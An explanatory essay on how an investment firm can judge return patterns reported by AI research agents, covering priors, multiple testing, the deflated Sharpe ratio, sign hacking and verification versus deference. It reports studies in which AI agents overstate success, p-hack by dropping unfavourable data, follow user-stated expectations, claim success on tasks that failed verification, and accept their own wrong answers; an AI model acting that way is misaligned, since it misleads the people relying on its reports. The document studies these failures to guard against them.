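Results from other markets also help show whether a pattern is real. Jensen and colleagues tested 153 patterns across 93 countries. They first assumed that each pattern earned nothing beyond its reward for market risk, then raised their estimate if it did well, if similar patterns did well and if it worked abroad. They judged that 82.4% held up. Two of the three researchers also work at AQR, an investment firm that may trade on such patterns itself.

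The firm could do something similar on a small scale by testing prepaid expenses in Japan and Germany and looking up the record of inventory growth and accruals. It should count each result only once, so if it uses the Japanese result to set its prior, it can't use that result again as confirmation.

### Mistaking ignorance for a low prior

Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about accruals is surprised by the prepaid-expenses finding, gives it a prior of 1%, and concludes from the backtest that it is at most 48% likely to be real. A colleague who knows the record of similar ratios starts from 44% and, using the same backtest, concludes that it is at most 99% likely. The first analyst's figure is lower because they treated their own lack of information as a reason to think the pattern improbable.

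An analyst can catch this mistake by imagining the opposite result. If the agent had reported that companies with fast-growing prepaid expenses *outperform*, and the analyst would have found that no easier to believe, then the analyst had no expectation that the actual result could contradict. But someone who knows the standard model of share returns expects high-beta shares to earn more, and would be right to ask for strong evidence that they don't.

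A user with no idea whether a pattern is real needs to base the prior on how similar candidates have done, rather than default to 50%. With a 50% prior, Harvey's ticker-letter portfolio could come out as more than 99% likely to be real.

Asking the agent for a probability is a poor substitute. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents simulated monthly returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent could submit a forecasting model and had to state the probability that the model would forecast better than the average of past returns. When the three commercial agents concluded that their models would beat this average, they gave average probabilities of 59% to 69%, but the models beat it in only 35% to 48% of those cases.

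### The argument that only unfamiliar patterns can pay

Some investors see unfamiliarity as an advantage because they think only unfamiliar patterns can still make money. When a profitable pattern becomes widely known, traders buy the shares it picks out and sell the others until the profit disappears. The same concern affects how people build trading agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of these systems, lists variety among an agent's signals as a way to limit crowding, which is when too many traders hold the same positions.

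The best-known evidence comes from McLean and Pontiff (2016), *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*. They followed 97 predictors from 80 published studies. The average long-short portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original sample, 0.402% between the end of that sample and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Comparing each predictor with its own earlier record, they estimated that returns fell by 26% before publication and 58% after it.

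McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck and selective reporting could explain, because some traders may have learned of the predictors before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. Other results support this explanation. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers bet more heavily against the shares predicted to do badly. Returns also fell less where the shares were hard or risky to trade.

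There is therefore good evidence that known patterns pay less on average. But McLean and Pontiff also found evidence that returns don't disappear entirely after publication, so familiar patterns can still pay. The change in returns also varies widely among predictors. McLean and Pontiff cite earlier research in which the returns to momentum rose after a well-known 1993 paper about it.

It is less certain how much of the fall came from publication. Chen and colleagues mined data for ratios that nobody had published, and these lost about as much after their sample periods as published predictors did. Publication may still have contributed, because traders who act on research about accruals also move the prices that related ratios depend on. Jensen and colleagues add that some fall is normal for any estimate that was partly inflated by luck. They also cite research that found a reliable decline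 after publication only in the United States.

All 97 predictors in the study had already appeared in journals, so the results do not show what share of unfamiliar patterns are real. Being unknown may make a real pattern more profitable, but it doesn't make a pattern more likely to be real.

Expected returns give a rough way to compare published and unpublished patterns. A published predictor that earned 0.60% a month in its original sample would keep about 42% of that on average, or 0.25% a month before costs. This average already includes any predictors that were never real. Suppose an unpublished pattern would earn the full 0.60% if real and nothing otherwise. It would need a 42% probability of being real to match the published one. With a t-statistic of 3.0 and a prior of 1%, that probability is 48% in the best case, which is just enough, but only 19% on the stricter version.

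### The cost of checking only what surprises

Users who check only surprising findings will let through false ones that match what they expected. Suppose an agent reports 50 findings that surprise the firm, 35 of them false, and 50 that don't, 15 of them false. If the firm checks only the surprising findings and catches 80% of the false ones among them, it removes 28 and misses 7. It also accepts the 15 false findings that matched its expectations, which make up about two-thirds of the 22 errors that remain.

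The firm was right to check the surprising findings first, because they were more than twice as likely to be false. But it should not have treated the unsurprising ones as if they had already passed a check. It will tend to repeat this mistake, because each false finding it accepts makes the next similar one seem more plausible.

Expectations can influence the agent as well as the user. In another experiment, Liu gave the three commercial agents the same data with different instructions. In one version, Liu added a sentence telling the agents that prior research pointed to a real signal, and in another, a sentence telling them that forecasting was very unlikely to work.

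| Agent | Reported success, sceptical sentence | Reported success, no added sentence | Reported success, optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some shift is reasonable, because real prior research is evidence. But the optimistic sentence also led to more reports of success in data that contained no signal. An analyst who tells an agent what result they expect and then treats its agreement as confirmation counts their own belief twice. Harvey describes a similar risk with human research assistants, who may search for a result they think will please the researcher.

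Checking a surprising result can save researchers from a serious error. Harvey recounts an online experiment with 1,979 people in which political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than extremists, with a p-value of 0.001. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,300 more people before submitting it for publication, and the p-value was 0.59.

A result that fitted everyone's expectations could have been just as wrong, and people would have been less likely to test it again. Surprise is a good reason to check a finding, but expected findings need checking too. A firm that doesn't have time to check everything could check the surprising findings first, then a random sample of the rest. In the example above, a sample of 10 of the 50 expected findings would contain about 3 false ones, enough to warn the firm against trusting findings just because it expected them.

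## How the number of patterns tried changes what a result means

The prepaid-expenses rule's p-value of about 1 in 370 holds only if that rule was the only pattern tested. *Multiple testing* means trying many candidate patterns, some of which look strong by chance. An agent can score thousands of ratios and report only the best.

Suppose an agent tries K ratios that are all worthless and independent of one another. The chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 3.0, in either direction, is

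1 − (1 − 0.0027)^K.

| Ratios tried | Chance that at least one reaches 3.0 | Average monthly return of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.16% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 24% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.69% |

The last column assumes that each ratio's return has a standard error of 0.20% a month, the same as the prepaid-expenses rule, and that the agent picks whichever direction made money. The best of 1,000 worthless ratios would typically show a higher return than the prepaid-expenses rule, which earned 0.60% a month.

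As the number of patterns tried increases, the best result improves quickly at first and then slowly. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) approximates the largest t-statistic among K worthless candidates as √(2 ln(2K)). The approximation is somewhat too high for searches of this size, but it shows that the best result grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Even a short search therefore produces much of the inflation that a long one would.

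### Why 93% is not the chance that the finding is false

The 93% figure assumes that all 1,000 ratios are worthless. A user with a finding needs to know what share of such findings are real, which depends on how many real patterns there were for the agent to find.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 candidate patterns are real and the search detects half of those. Then 5 real patterns reach the 3.0 threshold, along with about 2.7 of the 990 worthless ones, so about 65% of the findings are real. If only 0.1% of the candidates are real, the search finds 0.5 real patterns on average and still about 2.7 false ones, so only about 16% of the findings are real.

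A search can be almost certain to produce at least one false finding even when most of its findings are real. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates are real, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the worthless ones has a ratio of 3.0 or more. But 50 of the real ones also reach 3.0, so about 95% of the findings are real.

These shares cover every finding with a t-statistic of at least 3.0, including some much higher. The prepaid-expenses rule only just reached 3.0, so it is less likely to be real than the average finding in that group. If every real pattern has an expected t-statistic of 3.0 (a 50% chance of detection), a result of exactly 3.0 has about a 31% chance of being real when 1% of candidates are real, and about a 4% chance when 0.1% are. The minimum Bayes factor gave higher upper limits of 48% and 8% for the same priors because it assumes the best case for the pattern, including its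 direction.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The number of patterns tried doesn't directly affect the share of findings that are real. If 1% of 10,000 candidates are real, the agent finds about 50 real patterns and 27 false ones, so 65% of the findings are still real.

A longer search makes each finding less credible if the extra candidates are less likely to be real patterns. Suppose the agent starts with 100 sensible ratios, of which 10 reflect real patterns, and about 95% of its findings are real. If it then adds 9,900 arbitrary ratios that include only 10 more real patterns, the share of all its findings that are real falls to about 27%.

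If a firm bases its prior on the share of real patterns among everything the agent searched, the prior already accounts for the length of the search. Requiring a higher t-statistic because the agent ran 10,000 tests would then count the same doubt twice. The firm would make the opposite mistake if it used the 44% estimate for accounting ratios when the agent also searched ticker letters and other implausible material.

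When an agent tries many versions of one pattern, the firm should adjust the t-statistic and leave the prior unchanged. Suppose the agent studies only prepaid expenses but measures their growth in 20 ways, with different divisors, time lags and samples, and reports the version with the highest t-statistic. The idea that prepaid expenses matter is as plausible as before, but the evidence for it is weaker. If the versions were independent, the highest t-statistic would be 3.0 or more by chance about 5% of the time. To adjust for this, the firm needs to know how many versions the agent tried.

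### Correlated candidates

Real candidates overlap. Prepaid expenses, inventories and total assets all tend to grow when a company expands, so testing all three gives luck fewer than three separate chances. Nikolopoulos measures this with the *effective multiplicity*:

K_eff = K² / (sum of squared correlations).

The sum covers the full table of correlations between the candidates' t-statistics, including each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. If the candidates are all independent, the sum and the effective multiplicity are both K. If they are all identical, the sum is K² and the effective multiplicity is 1.

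Suppose the agent tests 10 families of 10 ratios, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family and none between families. The squared correlations add up to 829, so the 100 ratios have an effective multiplicity of 10,000/829, or about 12. For 12 independent ratios, the chance that at least one reaches 3.0 by luck is about 3%, compared with 24% for 100 independent ones.

The true probability in this example is about 9%, because even closely related ratios can differ enough for one of them to show a strong result by chance. Nikolopoulos doesn't claim that effective multiplicity predicts extreme results for every set of correlations. A firm could do the calculation with both counts and treat the answers as a range.

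The strategies an AI agent tries in one search can overlap heavily, though the estimated number of independent ones depends a good deal on the measure. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) reports experiments in which language models proposed about 100 trading strategies per search, equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure. Another measure, based on the average correlation between strategies, typically gave 14 to 32 for searches of that length on US shares.

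### The winner's curse

Even when the chosen pattern is real, its measured return is too high on average, because patterns with lucky results are more likely to be chosen. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Suppose a ratio truly earns 0.40% a month with a standard error of 0.20%, so its expected t-statistic is 2.0. Its t-statistic will reach 3.0 in about 16% of samples. In those samples its measured return averages about 0.71%, more than 75% above the true figure. An agent that reports only t-statistics above 3.0 would therefore show the firm this ratio only when the sample overstated its return.

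The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero. Jensen and colleagues multiply the measured return by

κ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/T),

where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, T is the number of months, and τ is the typical size of true returns among patterns of this kind. They apply the formula to returns after removing the effect of the market, which the example can ignore if the two sides of the portfolio are equally sensitive to it.

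For the prepaid-expenses rule, σ²/T is (0.20%)². If τ is also 0.20%, κ is 0.5 and the best estimate of the rule's true return is 0.30% a month, the same as if we had added 240 earlier months in which the rule earned nothing on average. If τ is 0.10%, the estimate falls to 0.12% a month.

If τ is right, this calculation already accounts for the agent choosing the best ratio, but not for any changes the agent made to the data or method to improve the result. To correct for those changes, Jensen and colleagues shrink the estimate more and subtract a constant.

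### What the standard corrections need to know

| Correction | What the user must know |
|---|---|
| Fixed hurdle of t > 3.0 | The reported t-statistic |
| Bonferroni | The reported p-value and the number of tests |
| White's Reality Check | The returns of every candidate, month by month |
| False discovery rate | The p-value of every candidate |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of candidates, the spread of their Sharpe ratios, and the winner's returns |

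Harvey and colleagues proposed the hurdle of 3.0 because researchers had already tested so many patterns on the same data. The prepaid-expenses rule just meets it. The hurdle is easy to apply, but it is based on past academic testing and doesn't adjust for how many ratios a particular agent tried.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value of 0.0027 becomes 0.054, which just misses the usual 5% level. *Backtesting* explains how to convert an adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. In this example, 0.054 corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.93, and the annual Sharpe ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.43. With 100 tests, the Sharpe ratio would fall to 0.25. The correction reduces the Sharpe ratio too much if the tests overlap.

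White's Reality Check, which the economist Halbert White published in 2000, accounts for the overlap between candidate patterns. The user first subtracts each candidate's average return from its monthly returns, so that every candidate averages zero. The user then builds an artificial history by drawing months at random, usually in blocks, and records how well the best candidate did. After thousands of repetitions, the corrected p-value is the share of histories in which the best candidate did at least as well as the reported result. Each history uses the same months for every candidate, which preserves the correlations between them.

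The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of findings that are false, which is close to what the user wants to know. In the common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the user ranks all K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times the target rate, divided by K. That result and all those ranked before it count as findings. With 1,000 candidates and a target of 10%, the prepaid-expenses rule passes if at least 27 ratios, including itself, have p-values of 0.0027 or less. Luck alone would produce about 2.7 such p-values. Unlike under Bonferroni, other strong results therefore make the rule more credible.

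#### The deflated Sharpe ratio, worked through

The *deflated Sharpe ratio* compares the best strategy with what luck would typically give the best of N tries. Its threshold is

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where V is the variance of the N Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The bracket estimates how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of N tries will be, which is 2.53 for N = 100.

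Suppose the agent tried 100 independent ratios and their Sharpe ratios differed only by luck. With 20 years of data, luck gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.224. The threshold is then 0.224 × 2.53 = 0.57, and the prepaid-expenses rule, at 0.67, is only slightly above it. The last step converts this margin into a number between 0 and 1:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

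Both Sharpe ratios are now monthly. γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which measures how lopsided they are, and γ₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how often they are extreme. If the returns follow a bell curve, the expression in square brackets is (0.1935 − 0.1633) × √239 / 1.009 = 0.46, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.68.

| Ratios tried | Threshold (annual Sharpe ratio) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
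|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Analysts commonly require 0.95, and the prepaid-expenses rule falls below that if the agent tried seven or more ratios. If the agent also chose the direction of each trade after seeing the results, 100 ratios amount to 200 strategies, and the figure falls from 0.68 to 0.59. A value of 0.68 means that a rule whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would have done worse than the measured 0.67 about 68% of the time, not that the pattern has a 68% chance of being real.

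In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), a language model searched for strategies for trading US shares. The best of 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, above the threshold of 1.21, but the strategy was not accepted. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of trials, was 0.86. Over the next four years its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares. Four years is too short to prove the strategy worthless, but the result supports the decision not to accept it. The correction accounts only for the search, so it does not catch other errors, such as using future data. A rule that Gençay deliberately gave access to the next day's returns passed with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

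An agent can also lower the threshold by adding mediocre strategies to its record, because these reduce V faster than they increase the bracket. In the example above, adding 100 strategies with exactly average results would lower the threshold from 0.57 to 0.44 and raise the deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.68 to 0.85, with no new evidence about prepaid expenses. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay proposes two defences: a minimum value for V, fixed in advance, and a threshold that can rise but never fall.

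### Why an agent's tries are hard to count

Most of these corrections need a record of the failures, but the user may see only the successes. In the same study, Gençay ran 16 searches with no threshold, and all 16 reported a strategy, so a user would learn nothing from the fact that a search had reported one. Of 37 searches that had to clear a threshold based on their own trials, 36 reported no discovery. In both groups, the selected strategies' later returns were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

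Even a large published record can leave out the failures. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project in which a language model generated formulas to predict share returns. The project's published catalogue of 1,837 formulas excluded any that had failed on later data. The paper then checked every formula in a separate pool of 1,047. Of the 923 that could be scored, 252 (about 27%) had predicted in the wrong direction.

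Some searching happens within a single analysis. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents repeated a published employment analysis on other data, and their p-values bunched just below 0.05. Most of the bunching came from changes to the original method, including how they measured employment. Some choices looked more like habit, since the agents chose one measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result.

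Users can encourage this behaviour. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for experiments that compare two versions of a product. In several sessions it recommended dropping days with unfavourable results. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant effect, and occasionally this worked. Each extra comparison took almost no effort. An investment firm's agent could just as easily exclude the 2008 financial crisis or banks from its analysis.

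Rerunning the final code doesn't show what other configurations were tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that the chosen configuration may reproduce its result even though someone chose it for that result.

A list of estimates may not be enough either, because the agent can change how it interprets them. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that mentioned several models showing no relationship but answered "Yes" because one model showed a relationship. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents were told to look for results that supported a hypothesis. The two agents responded differently. One produced much the same estimates as before but nearly always concluded that they supported the hypothesis. The other reported fewer significant results in the favoured direction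 than it had without the instruction.

To judge the prepaid-expenses finding, the firm should ask for:

- a log of every run, including failed, abandoned and repeated ones, with monthly returns for each candidate;
- the number of versions of the prepaid-expenses rule, counting changes of definition, period, sample and control variables;
- the rule by which the agent chose what to report, and whether it was in place before the results came in;
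- the instructions the agent received.

Some corrections require monthly returns, not just summary figures. *VST* (2026), which describes a system in which agents exchange trading signals, selected the best 20 of 852 portfolios. It stored each portfolio's Sharpe ratio but not its returns, so it couldn't calculate a full deflated Sharpe ratio.

Chen and Wang (2026) give an example of good disclosure in *The Price of Thought*, which tests whether language models trade better when they reason for longer. They fixed their plan in advance, reported every comparison and kept failed outputs in the results. They also sent some requests three times, and for two of the three models the measured effect of extra reasoning changed sign between runs in at least one setting. So when a user runs an agent several times and keeps the best answer, each run counts as another attempt at finding a pattern.

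If the firm can't get a log of the agent's tries, it can work out how many would undermine the result. A p-value of 0.0027 stays below 5% after a Bonferroni correction for up to 18 tests, and a research agent has very likely run more than 18 independent tests. The firm can also correct for an upper limit on the number of tries. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which describes a system that selects trading signals, does this and reports deflated Sharpe ratios below 0.95. It attributes them to having only one year of data and a cautious correction, and relies on other tests instead.

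### Choosing controls until the sign changes

An agent can strengthen or reverse a finding by its choice of *control variables*, the other characteristics that a regression holds constant while it estimates the effect of interest. In *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, Hu and Yang (2026) study what happens when someone picks a control because it changes the sign of a result.

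With one control and all variables on the same scale, the estimated effect of x on y is

(r_xy − r_xv × r_vy) / (1 − r_xv²),

where v is the control and each r is the correlation between two variables. Suppose prepaid-expense growth has a correlation of −0.05 with later returns. Total asset growth has a correlation of −0.10 with later returns and 0.70 with prepaid-expense growth. Without the control, the effect of prepaid-expense growth is −0.05. With it, the effect is (−0.05 + 0.07) / 0.51, or about +0.04. Fast-growing prepaid expenses now seem to be good for returns.

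Both numbers can be correct. The first compares all companies, and the second compares companies whose total assets grew at the same rate. The result is misleading if the agent tried hundreds of controls and kept the one that produced the desired sign. Hu and Yang prove that, for any dataset of this kind, some possible control would reverse the sign. With enough candidates, a search is very likely to find one, and the reversed effect can also have a high t-statistic.

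This can happen without any intent to mislead. Hu and Yang cite research on economic growth that considered 67 possible explanatory variables and ran nearly 89 million regressions. Among the 18 leading variables, half changed sign in more than 2% of the estimates.

Hu and Yang's methods for detecting sign hacking require additional or independent data. A firm without such data can still ask for the estimate with no controls and with each set of controls the agent tried. If the coefficient on prepaid-expense growth changes sign when the regression includes asset growth, the finding is mostly about expanding companies. If it changes sign only with one obscure control, the firm should give the estimate with that control little weight.

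### Whether published patterns survive these corrections

Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang found in 2020 that only 35% of published patterns held up in their tests, and only 18% after they corrected for multiple testing. Jensen and colleagues put the share that held up at 82.4%. They changed the analysis one step at a time, which shows where the difference comes from.

| Step | Share that held up |
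|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more patterns, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Exclude patterns that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Measure returns after removing the effect of the market | 82.4% |
| Add a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a joint model of all the patterns | 82.4% |

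The standard correction lowers the share by only about 7 percentage points, while removing the effect of the market raises it by 21, so most of the disagreement is about what to measure. For instance, Hou, Xue and Zhang count the low-beta pattern as a failure because it earns little or nothing in raw returns, even though the standard model predicts a loss. An investor who can offset the portfolio's exposure to the market should care about the market-adjusted return.

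Portfolio construction matters because tiny companies can dominate a result. The blog post *Pockets of Replicability* notes that many original studies gave small companies the same weight as large ones. Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted shares by market value. Jensen and colleagues did too, but capped the largest weights and compared the top and bottom thirds of shares instead of tenths. They consider these choices more robust, but a sceptic could reply that they are further choices that happen to raise the success rate.

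The two sides also treat related patterns differently. A standard correction makes the test stricter with each extra pattern tried. Jensen and colleagues model the patterns jointly, using the other patterns and results from other countries to help estimate each one. If a pattern earned 10% in the United States and nothing abroad, they would average the two to 5%, then shrink that further, perhaps to 2.5%, and use the result as the forecast for both the United States and abroad.

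One test of this approach used patterns that its model accepted and the standard correction rejected. After the original studies' sample periods, an average of these patterns still earned market-adjusted returns in the United States, with a t-statistic above 5. This is good evidence that strict corrections discard real patterns. Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the high success rate, since more cautious assumptions about it lowered the US rate only to 81.5% or 79.8%.

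The 82.4% figure applies to patterns that had already passed academic review, so the firm can't use it as the prior for whatever an agent finds. The firm could use the same method on the agent's candidates, but only with the full log of patterns the agent tried. If the agent reported 12 related ratios that did well and left out 200 that didn't, the method would make all 12 look more credible than they are.

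## Verifying a finding and deferring to the system that produced it

*Verification* means testing a finding against evidence whose errors are independent of the system's. *Deference* means accepting a finding because the system produced it, without independent evidence for the finding itself. In the prepaid-expenses case, an accountant who recomputes the ratio from companies' published accounts and gets the agent's numbers has verified the calculation. A manager who accepts the numbers because the agent's earlier work was good is deferring, which, unlike cognitive surrender, can be a considered choice.

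Some work that feels like checking is still deference. An analyst who spends an afternoon reading the agent's report is relying on the agent, because everything in the report came from it.

### Six claims in one finding

The firm doesn't have to verify everything or defer on everything, because the finding contains several claims.

| Claim | How it could be false | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
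| The data are right | The database shows accounts before companies published them | The original company filings |
| The calculation is right | The code matches returns to the wrong month | A second calculation by someone who hasn't seen the code |
| The result exceeds chance, given the search | The ratio was the luckiest of thousands | Data the agent has never used |
| The pattern will persist | Other traders have found it too | Later returns |
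| The pattern survives costs | The shares are expensive to trade or borrow | Prices from brokers |
| The stated reason is the true one | Prepaid expenses rise only because the company is expanding | The same companies' later profits |

A trader needs all of the first five claims to be true. Suppose the firm gives the data a 95% chance of being right. Assuming at each step that the earlier claims are true, it then gives a 90% chance that the calculation is right, 60% that the pattern exceeds chance, 70% that it persists and 70% that it survives costs. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the rule will make money.

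If the firm then confirms that the data are right, the 25% rises only to 26%. If it confirms that the result exceeds chance, the figure rises to 42%. Checking the claims that are easiest to verify may therefore raise the probability least. A firm could reasonably defer to its data supplier and spend its time checking the search.

### Lange's argument about deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Lange (2025) asks when people should defer to AI systems. He starts from the idea of an *epistemic authority*, someone who is much better placed than you to find the truth about a subject and is able and willing to help you find it. A doctor is an authority for most patients, but not necessarily for another doctor. Lange argues that an AI system could qualify too, if authority depends on being reliable and not on having beliefs.

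The strongest view of deference is *preemptionism*, which holds that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, not just add to them. Its supporters argue that if a system has a better track record than you do, giving weight to your own opinion will make you less accurate.

Suppose a system correctly classifies patterns as real or spurious 80% of the time, an analyst does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the analyst wrong in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4), while the reverse happens in 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The system is therefore right in 73% of their disagreements (32/44), so the analyst should always adopt its classification.

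But the analyst's opinion is still useful, because the system's verdict is 86% likely to be right when the two agree and 73% likely when they disagree. That difference matters when deciding how much to invest. The track-record argument gives the analyst a reason to adopt the system's verdict, but not to ignore their own evidence.

The argument also assumes that the analyst is equally reliable in every case. Suppose the analyst has special knowledge in 10 of 100 cases and is right 95% of the time in those 10. Deferring to the system in all 100 cases gives 80 correct verdicts, while using the analyst's judgment in those 10 gives about 81.5. If the analyst only imagines having special knowledge and is right in 60% of the 10 cases, the total falls to 78.

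Lange raises three objections to preemptionism:

- An authority may not have considered something the user knows. If an AI system has a good record and its workings are hidden, users may wrongly assume that it has already taken their information into account.
- People can become stuck with a bad source. Human experts often give themselves away by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and AI output may contain no such signs.
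- Users who give up their own reasons may get none in return, because some systems provide only an answer.

The last objection applies more to a model that ranks variables than to an agent that supplies code and a rationale. The second objection also needs to be qualified somewhat, since agents can state how confident they are, although the probabilities of success they stated in Liu's experiments were too high.

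Lange prefers a *total evidence view*, on which the output of an AI authority is one reason among all those the user has. The user normally defers, but holds back or reconsiders if the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. This rule is cruder than the principle behind it, because it covers only whether to defer, and an investor also needs to know how confident to be.

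Lange notes that preemptionism is most attractive when a person has no earlier beliefs about the question, which is the position of someone facing an unexpected pattern. But a firm with no opinion about prepaid expenses still has relevant evidence, such as the record of similar ratios and the probable length of the agent's search. Its accountants may also know of a rule change that moved some items out of prepaid expenses partway through the 20 years.

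### Whether AI systems have earned deference on financial patterns

Both preemptionism and Lange's alternative apply only to systems that have demonstrated their reliability. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify, because a system would need to stay accurate over time, have its accuracy checked regularly and give users some way to notice failures.

The loan model in the savings-bank experiment comes fairly close to justifying deference, because its accuracy on past loans is known. The case for deferring to research agents that look for return patterns is much weaker. In 110 of Liu's simulated datasets, no predictor had any effect, yet in 16% to 44% of these datasets the four agents reported that their models would beat the average of past returns. A standard regression test, corrected for multiple testing, gave a false alarm in 8%.

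Two of the agents also detected more of the strongest real effects than the test did, but they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu compared each agent with a test that allowed as many false alarms, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better, and an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, was worse. The simulation favoured the test somewhat, since each dataset contained at most one real predictor with a simple linear effect. Still, these agents had not shown the greater reliability that would justify deferring to them when a user can run a regression.

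Records from trading are hard to use. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) examines 18 studies of trading systems built on language models, and describes published results that don't give readers enough information to reconstruct the Sharpe ratio or account for all the costs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of activity by two groups of agents. It calculates profits from completed trades, not from the agents' own reports. Three apparent advantages disappeared when the researchers compared them with a concrete baseline.

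The same study found that positions opened on the same day tend to gain or lose together. Treating them as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, 1,000 such positions provided only as much information as about 160 independent ones.

### What record would justify deference

A useful record shows how often the system reports a pattern when there is one and how often it reports one when there is none. The first rate divided by the second is the Bayes factor for the system's report.

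Liu's next experiment shows how much these rates can change. Liu added one sentence telling the commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried. The real signals in this test explained 1% of the variation in monthly returns.

| Agent | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with the rule | Real signals reported without the rule | Real signals reported with the rule |
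|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Without the rule, Opus 5.5 was about 2.2 times as likely to report success when there was a signal as when there was none, and with the rule it was about 15 times as likely. If a user initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a signal, a reported success raises that to about 20% without the rule and 62% with it. The 62% is uncertain because the 3% false-alarm rate with the rule is based on only three false alarms. If the true rate were 8%, the probability would be about 38%.

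A firm could build a similar record for its own agent. It could shuffle each month's returns among the companies in its real database, so that no accounting ratio can predict them except by luck. If the agent reports no patterns in any of 60 such datasets, its false-alarm rate is probably below 5%, since an agent with a 5% rate would pass all 60 only about one time in 20. The firm could then add artificial patterns of known size and count how many the agent finds. Both tests would take far less time than waiting for live returns.

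The record would apply only to the version and instructions that the firm tested. Liu points out that OpenAI supplied Sol and Terra under undated names, so the models behind them could change without notice. The record also wouldn't show whether real patterns persist or remain profitable after costs. If the record were good, the firm could defer to the agent on whether a result exceeds chance and still verify the agent's other claims.

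### How much a second opinion is worth

A firm without such a record needs to verify, and a check is worth little if it tends to go wrong in the same cases as the agent. Suppose 30% of the agent's findings are wrong, and a checker confirms 95% of the correct ones. If the checker repeats the agent's error with probability r, then

chance of error after agreement = 0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7 × 0.95).

For r = 80%, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.665), or 27%. For r = 5%, it is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.665), or 2%.

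| Checker repeats the error | Chance of error after agreement | Chance of error after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 20% | 8% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 89% |

A checker that confirms wrong findings as often as correct ones adds no information. A checker that repeats 80% of the original system's errors is slightly more useful than its agreement alone suggests, because its disagreement is a warning that a finding may be wrong. Repeating the check won't help much if the checker makes the same mistake every time.

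### Rerunning the code or asking the same model

Rerunning the same code on the same data normally gives the same answer whether the code is right or wrong, so it leaves the 30% chance of error almost unchanged. It does test whether the reported number came from that code, which is worth a few minutes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when verification confirmed none of them.

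Another check is to ask the agent to write the analysis again from scratch. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) finds that identical requests can lead to different analyses and conclusions. In one task, the record that counted as first depended on how the analysis sorted ties. The paper recommends running the analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. Repeated runs can expose a one-off mistake, but not a misunderstanding that recurs in every run.

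There is good evidence that models can be poor judges of their own answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, gave six models questions about medical images and then asked each one, in a new session, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, even though the researchers hid where the answers came from.

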